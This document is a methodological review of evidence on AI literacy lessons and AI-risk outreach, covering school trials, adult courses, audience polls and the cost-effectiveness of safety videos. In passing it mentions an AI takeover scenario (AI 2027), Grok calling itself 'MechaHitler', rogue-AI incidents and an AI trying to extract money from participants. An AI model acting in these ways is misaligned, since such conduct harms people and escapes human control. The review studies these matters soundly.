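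If the people who return differ from those who drop out, researchers can reweight their answers. Suppose 80% of older participants return but only 50% of younger ones. Each older person's answer then counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times and each younger person's counts twice, which restores the original mix of ages. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the researchers recorded. In the example of the annoying film, reweighting by age would not help, but reweighting by support for a treaty, measured before the film, might.

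Another approach is to calculate how much dropout could have distorted the results. To compute Lee bounds, researchers remove the surplus respondents from the group with the higher response rate, first by deleting its highest answers and then, separately, by deleting its lowest. This gives a range for the effect among people who would have answered whichever group they were in. The method assumes that the programme made people only more likely to respond, or only less likely. For the misconception groups that lost 8% and 20%, it would mean deleting about 13% of the first group's answers. Margalit and Raviv used a simpler method. For workers who missed the final survey, they first assumed that opinions had returned to where they started, then that the immediate change had lasted in full. Their main findings held under both assumptions.

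Dropout can also distort a persistence rate. If the people a film moved most are the least likely to answer the follow-up survey, the effect will seem to have faded even if nobody's opinion has changed since the first survey. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) avoided this by recalculating the immediate effect using only the conversations that had follow-up answers.

They had also recruited from a pool of people who take surveys for money. A campaign that emails its viewers a year later will probably get replies from far fewer than 69% of them, and at low response rates the bounds can become too wide to be useful. Paying people to answer would improve such an evaluation more than any later adjustment.

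## Trials of AI lessons in schools and courses for adults

Two meta-analyses have found large average effects from AI lessons in schools. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) pools 57 effect sizes from 16 articles and reports an average effect on AI literacy of g = 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.24. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* (2024) combines 64 studies and reports an average effect of 0.90. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.89 means that the average pupil who took a class scored higher than about 81% of pupils who did not.

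The close match is partly a coincidence, because the Korean studies measured creative problem-solving, computational thinking and other outcomes as well as AI literacy. At least 30 of the 64 were unpublished master's theses, and many of these tested lessons that the researcher had designed. The Korean effect was large for knowledge and thinking skills but only medium for attitudes and feelings, which matter more to a sponsor who wants to change how people see AI.

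### Why the effects look so large

Many of the tests closely match what the lessons taught. In *An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms*, Zhang, Lee and Moore evaluated a 30-hour American course called DAILy, which two teachers taught to 89 middle-school pupils. The comparison group was 69 pupils from the previous school year, who had no AI lessons. Both groups took the same multiple-choice test at the start and the end. The test covered the course's topics, such as supervised learning and neural networks. The researchers had helped to develop both the course and the test.

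The pupils who took the course improved on their own starting scores by d = 0.88, almost exactly the pooled figure. But the comparison group improved by 0.28 without any AI lessons, perhaps because they had seen the questions before. At the end, the course group averaged 64% and the comparison group 56%, a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations. Using a comparison group therefore reduces the apparent effect by about a third. Some of the remaining effect may be due to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which came during the year of the course but after the comparison group's year had ended.

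*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* found that trainees' scores may improve on a course's own quizzes but not on a general AI literacy test. But the groups were very small (the first had 13 trainees), so the general test could have missed a real gain.

Studies that use self-ratings can find even larger effects. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a one-day workshop by Day of AI Australia, which gives schools free AI lessons. Pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge rose by the equivalent of about one standard deviation. The study had no control group, and two of the five researchers belonged to the programme. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not match the 205 responses from before the workshop with the 163 from after it.

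One Australian result is harder to dismiss. The share of pupils who knew that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, while the share who thought a microwave does barely changed, from 10.2% to 11.0%. Pupils who only wanted to please the organisers would probably have ticked both more often.

A rise in self-ratings can look much less impressive when compared with a control group. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people who used an interactive simulation about language models rated their own AI literacy at 3.56 on average before and 3.77 after. But across the topics tested, people who had used a static tutorial gave almost identical ratings afterwards, and those who had seen no AI tutorial did not rate themselves significantly lower. A before-and-after survey alone would have made the whole rise look like an effect of the simulation. Verí argues that self-ratings remain useful for measuring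 confidence.

Small trials also exaggerate effects if journals publish only the successful ones. In a trial comparing two groups of 20 pupils, a difference in scores is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.64 standard deviations. If AI lessons really raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly one such trial in seven would find a difference that large. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

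There is evidence of this problem in research on using AI tools to teach other subjects. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examines 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and finds strong signs of severe publication bias. Studies of AI lessons may be less affected, and the Korean review's use of theses should help, because students can report disappointing results in a thesis without needing a journal to accept them.

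Despite these problems, DAILy's pupils did better than the comparison group on a test of the course's content. But a sponsor planning a similar course should expect a gain closer to 0.58 than 0.89, and should not assume that it will extend beyond what the lessons covered.

### Do pupils use AI more wisely?

A pupil can know how a chatbot works and still copy its mistakes. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment on this with final-year secondary students in Estonia. Some students, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT predicts words, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Every student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and could accept each answer or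 choose a different option.

Those who had read the lesson adopted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of its right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right decision about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them to recognise its mistakes. Yet they rated their knowledge of how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely more highly than the control group rated theirs.

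Puppart and Aru's trial was too small to show whether the lesson worked. They invited 72 schools, ten took part, and the analysis covers 36 students. The 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on how often students adopted wrong answers runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson may have helped substantially. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance.

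Half of the answers were wrong by design, which made suspicion more useful than it usually is. The answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models make far fewer mistakes on puzzles like these. If ChatGPT had been right 19 times out of 20 and the students had behaved the same way, those who read the lesson would have made the right decision 63% of the time, compared with 79% for the control group.

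A longer lesson with practice had better results. The two-hour workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 how chatbots produce text and why they fail. The pupils then tried prompts in small groups, judged the replies and improved the prompts. Two days later they used a chatbot to work on six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. A comparison group did the same problems without attending the workshop.

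The table compares how often students in the two studies accepted good and bad suggestions. A good suggestion was a correct answer in Estonia and a complete prompt in France.

| Group | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted bad suggestions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, read the lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| Estonia, control group | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| France, attended the workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |
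| France, comparison group | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |

A wider gap means better judgement. The Estonian lesson appears to have narrowed the gap and the French workshop to have widened it, although both changes could be due to chance. Other French results were clearer. After accepting a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the comparison group. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

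However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils, more than a fifth of those who took part, attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The study also cannot show whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

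Practice is a plausible reason for the better results in France, since the French pupils checked a chatbot's work themselves while the Estonian students only read about doing so. But the studies also differed in the students' ages, the task and the length of the lesson, and neither directly compared practice with reading.

Research suggests that warning people to be careful with AI advice is not enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 400 people received AI advice on logic questions and on estimating numbers from images. A disclaimer and two other aids each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not help people to rely on the advice only when it was good. TRR 318, a research centre based at Paderborn University, reports similar results from experiments in which people classified images with an increasingly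 unreliable AI adviser. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

The 15-minute exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* raises the same question about discernment. Researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the part of a language model in training or to watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then dealt with an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no particular cause or promoted a hotel. Those who did the exercise had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched the video (confidence interval 4% to 65%).

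Persuasion rates were lower in all three situations, so participants may have become harder to persuade of anything. Among those who paid, people who had done the exercise gave more to the charity and less to the AI without a cause. That suggests better judgement, but comparing only the people who paid loses the benefit of random assignment.

### Two large trials in China

Two Chinese trials are large enough to give more reliable answers, but neither seems to have published its results yet. *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes a trial of an AI ethics workshop in which 1,500 pupils were randomised in groups. The abstract says findings will be presented but does not report the workshop's effect. It includes only early comments from a principal and pupils that such workshops are needed.

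For the other trial, described in *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, Chen and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to randomise about 60 classes, with some 3,000 pupils, to a 45-minute lesson or their normal timetable. Teachers follow a script, and pupils earn tokens for school supplies in tasks such as checking facts in AI-generated text. The pupils take tests within 48 hours of the lesson and again three months later.

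Randomising whole classes makes the trial less precise than randomising 3,000 pupils individually would, because classmates share a teacher and influence each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the trial is about as precise as one with 500 individually randomised pupils. It should still be able to detect an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, far smaller than the pooled averages. The registration is also inconsistent. It lists 60 classes in one part and 50 in another, and in one place it calls the lesson an "anti-fraud" module.

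The lesson is meant to change attitudes as well as skills. It encourages pupils to see AI as a tool that adds to human abilities instead of a competitor that will replace them. Because this reassuring view is disputed, researchers should report whether pupils agree with it more separately from whether they check facts more carefully.

### Courses for adults

Adults usually take AI courses by choice, and many do not finish. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, evaluated a free online course that the Open University of Cyprus ran from April to June 2025. It had eight units of short videos, quizzes, assignments and weekly live sessions, and required no technical background. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished.

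| Average score (1 to 5) among people who finished | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy | 3.78 | 4.06 | +0.65 |
| Agreement with positive statements about AI | 3.79 | 3.87 | +0.17 |
| Agreement with negative statements about AI | 2.73 | 2.76 | +0.06 (not significant) |

The course made people feel more capable and slightly more enthusiastic. Agreement rose significantly for only one of the eight negative statements, that organisations use AI unethically. Agreement that AI might take control of people, another statement on the scale, did not change significantly.

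Kasinidou and colleagues had no control group, so they cannot separate the course's effect from other influences in those months or from participants' wish to show that they had learned something. The people who finished the course also do not represent the public, since 72% had a master's degree and another 7% had a doctorate. Their self-rated literacy rose by an average of 0.28 points, but the average rise among everyone who registered would be 0.14 points if those who did not finish had not changed at all.

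Elements of AI has reached far more people, but its 2 million sign-ups do not show how many students finished, what they learned or whether they see AI differently. With so many applicants, its organisers could find out cheaply by asking a random half of one month's new students to wait three months, then surveying both halves before the waiting half starts. Those who wait would be a control group as interested in AI as those who start at once.

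Evaluators can also look at what people do after a course. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, 2026) studied an online course for 87 university educators, who built chatbots for their own work. They analysed the 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. They note that most evidence for training educators in AI comes from self-ratings, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what happens in practice.

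### Does knowing more make people trust AI less?

Most of these courses teach how AI works and how to use it, and several left students more favourable to it. The DAILy pupils developed more positive attitudes to AI and its effect on their future careers than the comparison group did. The Cypriot students became more interested in using AI in daily life. Surveys show a similar pattern. Among 1,482 nursing students in *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, those with higher AI literacy had more favourable attitudes (r = 0.29) and less anxiety about AI (r = −0.43), but this may be because people who like AI learn more about it.

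Other evidence suggests that knowledge lowers trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) conclude from earlier research in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that AI literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings people cannot see, while finding AI useful makes people rely on it more. In a randomised experiment with about 600 people, short lessons on ChatGPT and health raised knowledge and lowered trust. People who had seen an animation or a set of images were less willing than the control group to ask ChatGPT risky health questions, but just as willing to ask safer ones. The Estonian lesson did not produce this kind of selective caution. However, the ChatGPT experiment measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

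Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale among people who did the exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, and by nearly as much among those who watched the history video, so the fall was not specific to the exercise. The researchers suggest this happened because the exercise and the video both discussed AI's limitations.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because enthusiasm for AI is different from trust in it. *Positive and Negative Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and E-Healthy Diet Literacy* summarises a study by Boztepe and colleagues in which nursing students who scored higher on judging AI had more positive attitudes but also recognised more of its drawbacks. Many courses demonstrate both AI's uses, which probably increases enthusiasm, and its failures, which probably reduces trust.

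Haritz and colleagues want schools to aim for calibrated trust, meaning that people's confidence in a system matches what it can do. By that standard, a rise or fall in average trust is neither good nor bad in itself, so an evaluator should check whether students accept good advice more often than bad. The Estonian and French studies made this check possible.

All of this evidence concerns trust in the AI systems people use now. Someone could learn to catch every error a chatbot makes and still have no view on whether people will be able to control much more capable systems. The evidence modestly supports the hope behind Elements of AI, but gives campaigners little reason to expect that ordinary AI lessons will make people more worried about existential risk.

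### Lessons on the risks of advanced AI

The evaluated courses largely leave out existential risk. DAILy's five main topics begin with a general introduction and end with neural networks that generate images, with discussion of bias and careers throughout. The Cypriot course has a unit on trustworthy AI, which covers discrimination and European law. Its other units cover everyday technologies such as search engines and recommendations. Neither syllabus lists the loss of human control as a topic. Some of the Cypriot students asked for more on ethics and the risks of AI.

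Day of AI Australia's lesson "AI Safety & Data Privacy" covers deepfakes, misinformation and the value of personal data. These are sensible subjects for teenagers, since 82% of the Australian pupils had seen deepfakes and only 34% were confident about what to do if they appeared in one. But anyone counting lessons on "AI safety" could greatly overestimate how many pupils have heard the arguments about losing control of advanced AI.

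Lessons on advanced AI would need to connect how AI systems learn with how they could affect society, and few school activities do this. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 133 school activities for teaching machine learning, of which only about 3% combined a technical and a societal view of the same algorithm. In another review, of 126 activities, nearly 60% of the entries on supervised learning involved using or running a model without much attention to how it works. Without some idea of how training shapes a system's behaviour, pupils would struggle to judge whether an advanced AI might pursue goals that nobody intended.

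The trials therefore provide almost no evidence about the effects of lessons on existential risk. Such lessons might raise concern, as short texts have done in experiments, or lower it if they also present the counterarguments. The Chinese trial, which assigned whole classes at random and included a test three months later, would be a good model for finding out.

### National requirements

Governments are expanding AI education faster than researchers can evaluate it. Since autumn 2025, Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. China Daily (2025) reported that a national policy issued in August 2025 calls for bringing AI into all aspects of education. Earlier Chinese plans listed by Wang include a 2021 framework for AI literacy in schools and a 2022 national curriculum standard that places AI within information technology classes.

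At eight hours a year, a pupil in Beijing would need almost four years to receive as much teaching as DAILy provided. A rule that covers every school in a city at once leaves no control group there. Researchers could compare cities that introduce lessons in different years, if someone tests pupils in both cities before the later one begins.

As first adopted, the European Union's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to make sure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The Act's definition of AI literacy, which Haritz and colleagues quote, includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty applied to people working with particular systems, not to schools or the general public, and an organisation could meet it by training staff without measuring whether anyone's judgement had improved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening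 the duty.

The international PISA tests of 15-year-olds will include media and AI literacy in 2029. The results will be more informative than self-ratings and will allow comparisons between countries. But the first round will have no earlier scores for comparison, so it cannot show whether pupils have improved. Countries that teach a lot about AI may also have richer schools or pupils who use chatbots more at home, so high scores there would not show whether the teaching was responsible.

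## Talks, videos and online channels: before-and-after surveys and audience counts

AI courses mostly leave out the argument that people might lose control of advanced AI, so people are more likely to encounter it in a talk, an article or an online video. Those who produce these usually survey their audience before and after, or only count it, and rarely run experiments.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues. One was that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

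Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously at the start and end of the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both polls.

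The average estimate among those 89 people rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest change among newcomers. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it the same.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
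| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about them.)

This is the pattern to expect if the arguments themselves change minds, since people who already know them have less to learn. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the ten lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. The familiarity question appeared only in the second poll, which makes it less reliable, because people whose views had just changed might have decided that they had known little before.

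The audience at this talk was unusually worried about AI before Soares spoke. Their median estimate was already about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question for AI Impacts in 2023, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and this self-selection makes the result a poor guide to how a sceptical or indifferent audience would react. The effect on such an audience could be larger, because their concern has more room to rise, or smaller, because they are less receptive.

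Half of the room is also missing from the result. If the other 91 people did not change their minds, the average shift across the whole audience was

6.4 × 89 / 180 = 3.2 points.

It would be even lower if people who disliked the talk were less likely to answer the second poll. Those who didn't answer it would have to have fallen by about 6 points on average to cancel the rise completely, which seems unlikely after a talk arguing the opposite.

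Demand effects, where people give the answers they think are wanted, are harder to allow for. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, Kestin chaired the conversation, and the two of them wrote the study. The audience answered minutes after listening to them both. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, though the anonymous poll should have reduced it. They also calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but the ratio would be the same if people had raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker.

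The size of the change is uncertain too. A person who moved from 59% to 61% crossed into a higher range, so the poll counted this as a 20-point rise. Views probably did shift that evening, especially among newcomers, but the poll cannot show whether the change lasted a week.

### Articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risk mainly through the press, began testing its kind of material much earlier. For a study published in March 2023, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through the survey platform Prolific. In each of ten surveys, 50 of them read the same article or watched the same video.

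In the before-and-after surveys, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, in order of likelihood. Georgiadis counted a person's awareness as increased if they moved AI up the list or added it. On average 40% did so, ranging from 26% to 64% across surveys. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

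The first measure cannot be negative because Georgiadis grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who did not change. Careless or random answers could therefore only add to the apparent effect. By the same rule, the AI Impacts poll in which 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them would count as a 20% success. The change in the average probability is the better measure because it includes decreases.

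Demand effects are a serious problem here, because participants answered the same questions twice within a few minutes, with an article or video about AI wiping out humanity in between. The Existential Risk Observatory's second round of surveys, in April 2023, gives some idea of how much this matters. It surveyed 350 Americans and used seven news items, including a Fox News clip in which the White House responded to concerns about AI.

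| News item | Awareness increased | Change in average extinction estimate (points) | Change in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About +8 | +1.5 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, White House response | About 30% | About +8 | +0.7 |

A White House press clip does not make a strong case for expecting extinction, but it raised the average estimate as much as The Economist did. The Observatory suggests that people responded more to sources they trusted. Much of the change may also have come from reminding people of AI and then asking them about it again. Separating these explanations would require a control group that watched something unrelated. Subtracting the Fox clip's result as a rough baseline would reduce The Economist's 52% to 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about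 19 points.

The share of the same participants answering "yes" to a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems rose from 24% to 39%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. Readers questioned the sample size and the use of Prolific, whose members are more liberal and better educated than the public. The Observatory replied, correctly, that 300 people are enough to detect a large change, but a bigger sample would not reduce demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

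In the informal pilot in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned, but this study also lacked a control group. Wilson randomly assigned people to one of four texts, but all four were about AI risk, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family.

The two rounds of Observatory surveys also show why a longer programme needs a control group. In December 2022, 7% of participants listed AI as a possible cause of extinction before they had seen any article or video. Four months later the figure was 12%, probably because of the press coverage that followed ChatGPT. If a lecture series had run over those months, organisers who surveyed only their audience, at the beginning and the end, could have mistaken this increase for an effect of the lectures.

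One reader of *Paper Summary The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk* objected to measuring the success of outreach by how many more people are frightened. The reply was that this is unavoidable and that people have a right to know, as they had with climate change in the 1990s. This is a reasonable argument for informing people, but it doesn't justify counting their fear as success.

### What the Observatory has done since

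Both rounds measured only immediate effects, and the second ended with a call for studies that follow people over time. In a 2025 comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, however, the Observatory's founder put its average "persistent conversion rate" at 22% and estimated that its media work had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. The 22% appears to be an assumption, because it is about half the immediate rate and the 2023 study had cited earlier research for the view that about half of such effects last.

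The total of 1.8 million changed minds is even less reliable. If 22% of readers change their minds, that total requires about 8 million readers. The founder based the audience figures mostly on newspapers' circulation and conceded that they may be high. Many people who receive a newspaper never open the page in question, whereas the people surveyed had agreed to read the article, so applying the survey rate to circulation figures will exaggerate the total.

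The Existential Risk Observatory has also kept asking new samples of about 300 Americans its question about three causes of extinction. The share naming AI was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The Observatory warns that the 34% means little by itself. It suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI, which the press covered heavily. Its own articles may have contributed, but these surveys cannot show whether they did.

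### Counting viewers

Online channels can reach more people than a lecture hall can hold, but the people who run them know less about their audiences. The best-documented case is AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its first long video, released in July 2025, dramatised AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a race between American and Chinese companies can end with a superintelligent AI destroying humanity. Its second was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

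| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | About $0.40 |
| Views at a later count in 2026 | Over 10 million | Over 3 million |

80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. The later figures come from its announcement of a third video, where it said it now wanted to set out the whole argument about AI risk at least once. The first video's success is a useful correction to the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where extinction was the least compelling theme, because millions of people will evidently watch a well-made story about extinction.

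View counts can overstate the number of people reached, since one person can watch twice, and the average view of either video lasted only about nine minutes. 80,000 Hours also sent its newsletter about the first video to 500,000 people, many of whom presumably already knew about AI risk.

80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change what people do. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less carefully selected and probably less engaged. The first video cost $0.11 per hour watched, so by this guess the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between $0.33 and $33. The organisation considers even $33 cheap compared with its other programmes. When a reader who works on evaluating animal charities asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the team replied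 that it had not yet settled on an end metric.

### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put such guesses on a common footing in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Both are connected with Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, including several AI safety videos. They wanted an equivalent of the measures that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare health charities. Their formula is

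quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost.

The first three terms give the total number of minutes people watched. The other three are weights that the evaluator has to choose:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers. An audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
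- Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well the video conveys something important. The reference point is an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety, which scores 1.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values. It runs from 1 for the message the evaluator most wants to spread to −1 for its exact opposite.

Because of Qm, the formula is not a neutral measure of how much a video improves people's thinking about AI. A funder who wants faster AI development and one who wants a pause should give the same video opposite scores.

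Abramovitch and Chen estimated, for example, that Miles's own channel had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and cost $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They set Qa at 12 and the other two weights at 1, which gives 31.6 × 12 = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They considered 150 to 300 typical of a good channel. For comparison, they estimated that a dollar buys about eight minutes of attention through YouTube advertising, or ten by paying people the world's average wage to watch.

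In the comments, Miles then corrected the inputs. The channel's true watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and videos Miles had made for another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 97.3 million. Miles also thought the grants came to only about $300,000. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid work. The result depends heavily on which figures one accepts.

| Assumptions for Robert Miles | Minutes (millions) | Cost | Qa | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
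|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality weights | 31.6 | $1 million | 1 | 32 |
| Audience weight given to the channel Rational Animations | 31.6 | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| Original estimate | 31.6 | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Corrected watch time | 46.4 | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Computerphile videos included | 143.7 | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Grants only, unpaid work left out | 143.7 | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |

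Better records could establish the watch time and most of the costs, but not the audience weight of 12. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. About 46 of the 50 were at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a regular social evening, and Abramovitch accepts that this biased the sample towards people close to the field. Such a sample leaves out viewers who watched the videos but were not inspired to act. The film-maker Michaël Trazzi added that for years Miles was almost the only person making such videos, so people who entered the field in that period had few others to name.

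Trazzi had a stake in the argument because Abramovitch and Chen had given Trazzi's TikTok clips an overall weight of only 0.1. By Trazzi's count, the clips had produced 4.15 million viewer-minutes for work valued at $26,000, or about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. A weight of 0.1 reduces that to 16, not much better than advertising. Trazzi first proposed a weight of 2, which would have raised it to 320, above most of the good channels, but halved the weight to 1 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they see. The clips could therefore be among the best or the worst investments on the list, depending on the weight, and well-informed people disagreed about it by a factor of ten.

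Even without the weights, the ranking would not be neutral, because counting views favours short clips and counting minutes favours long videos. When a commenter, Michael Dickens, used the original data to recalculate the list by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36, and Miles dropped to 7.

Abramovitch and Chen expected disagreement, so they published their spreadsheet to let people enter their own weights. They also said the results should not cause large shifts in funding. Mox nonetheless advertised a three-month fellowship for twenty video-makers with the claim that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, which it called "remarkable efficiency". That figure measures only viewing time, so it would be just as high if viewers learned nothing. Chen had mentioned the planned fellowship when introducing the estimates.

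### Is watching time the right thing to count?

Dickens objected that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters much less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people see a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the second option produces more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth less, but only slightly less, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, said that advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, apparently because short clips rarely persuade people to do anything. That supports giving long videos more weight, but buying a product is only loosely related to understanding an argument.

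In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi argued that if a video aims to get people to do something, evaluators should count how many do it. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video entirely about emailing political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5%. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which drew 1.4 million views. At the same rate it would have produced 35,000 emails, but people involved told Trazzi that it produced far fewer than the Siliconversations video. Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act, and later added weights for originality and for how neglected a type of video is.

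Emails are better evidence than minutes watched because they show that people acted. But they don't show whether anyone's opinion changed, since people who were already worried may just have found an easy way to act on their concern. Trazzi also concedes that counting quick actions could be short-sighted, because a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. Abramovitch agrees that action is what matters in the end and treats viewing time as an imperfect proxy for it. No one has shown how closely viewing time and action are related, and the comparison of Siliconversations with Rational Animations suggests that the relationship can be very weak.

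The list also contains only channels that survived. One commenter pointed out that anyone judging whether to fund AI safety videos in general should include the projects that collapsed or never found an audience. Including them would lower the average return, perhaps by a lot. The host of the channel Doom Debates complained that the method ignores future growth. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator could claim that their channel was about to grow.

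### Attempts to find out what viewers learn

Creators can see on YouTube how long people watched but not what they understood. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training films, raised this objection in the comments and offered an alternative. At the start of Percy's AI workshops, about 10% of participants rate the AI revolution as comparable in importance to the evolution of humans. By the end, about 40% do. This is another before-and-after survey run by the person who made the material, and it has the same weaknesses as the Harvard survey.

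In *The Race to Superintelligence*, Percy proposed a better experiment and asked for $24,375 to make an interactive version of AI 2027 in which viewers decide whether to win the race or slow down. A hundred people would watch it, another hundred would watch an otherwise identical film without the choices, and all would take tests of knowledge and attitudes immediately afterwards and six months later. Percy reports that people who had trained with an earlier interactive film were still 29% better at resuscitation after six months than those taught face to face. Donors on Manifund did not fund the project. Both groups would have seen a film about AI risk, so the experiment could have shown whether making choices helps people learn, but not whether either film changes attitudes. With 100 people in each group, it would also probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

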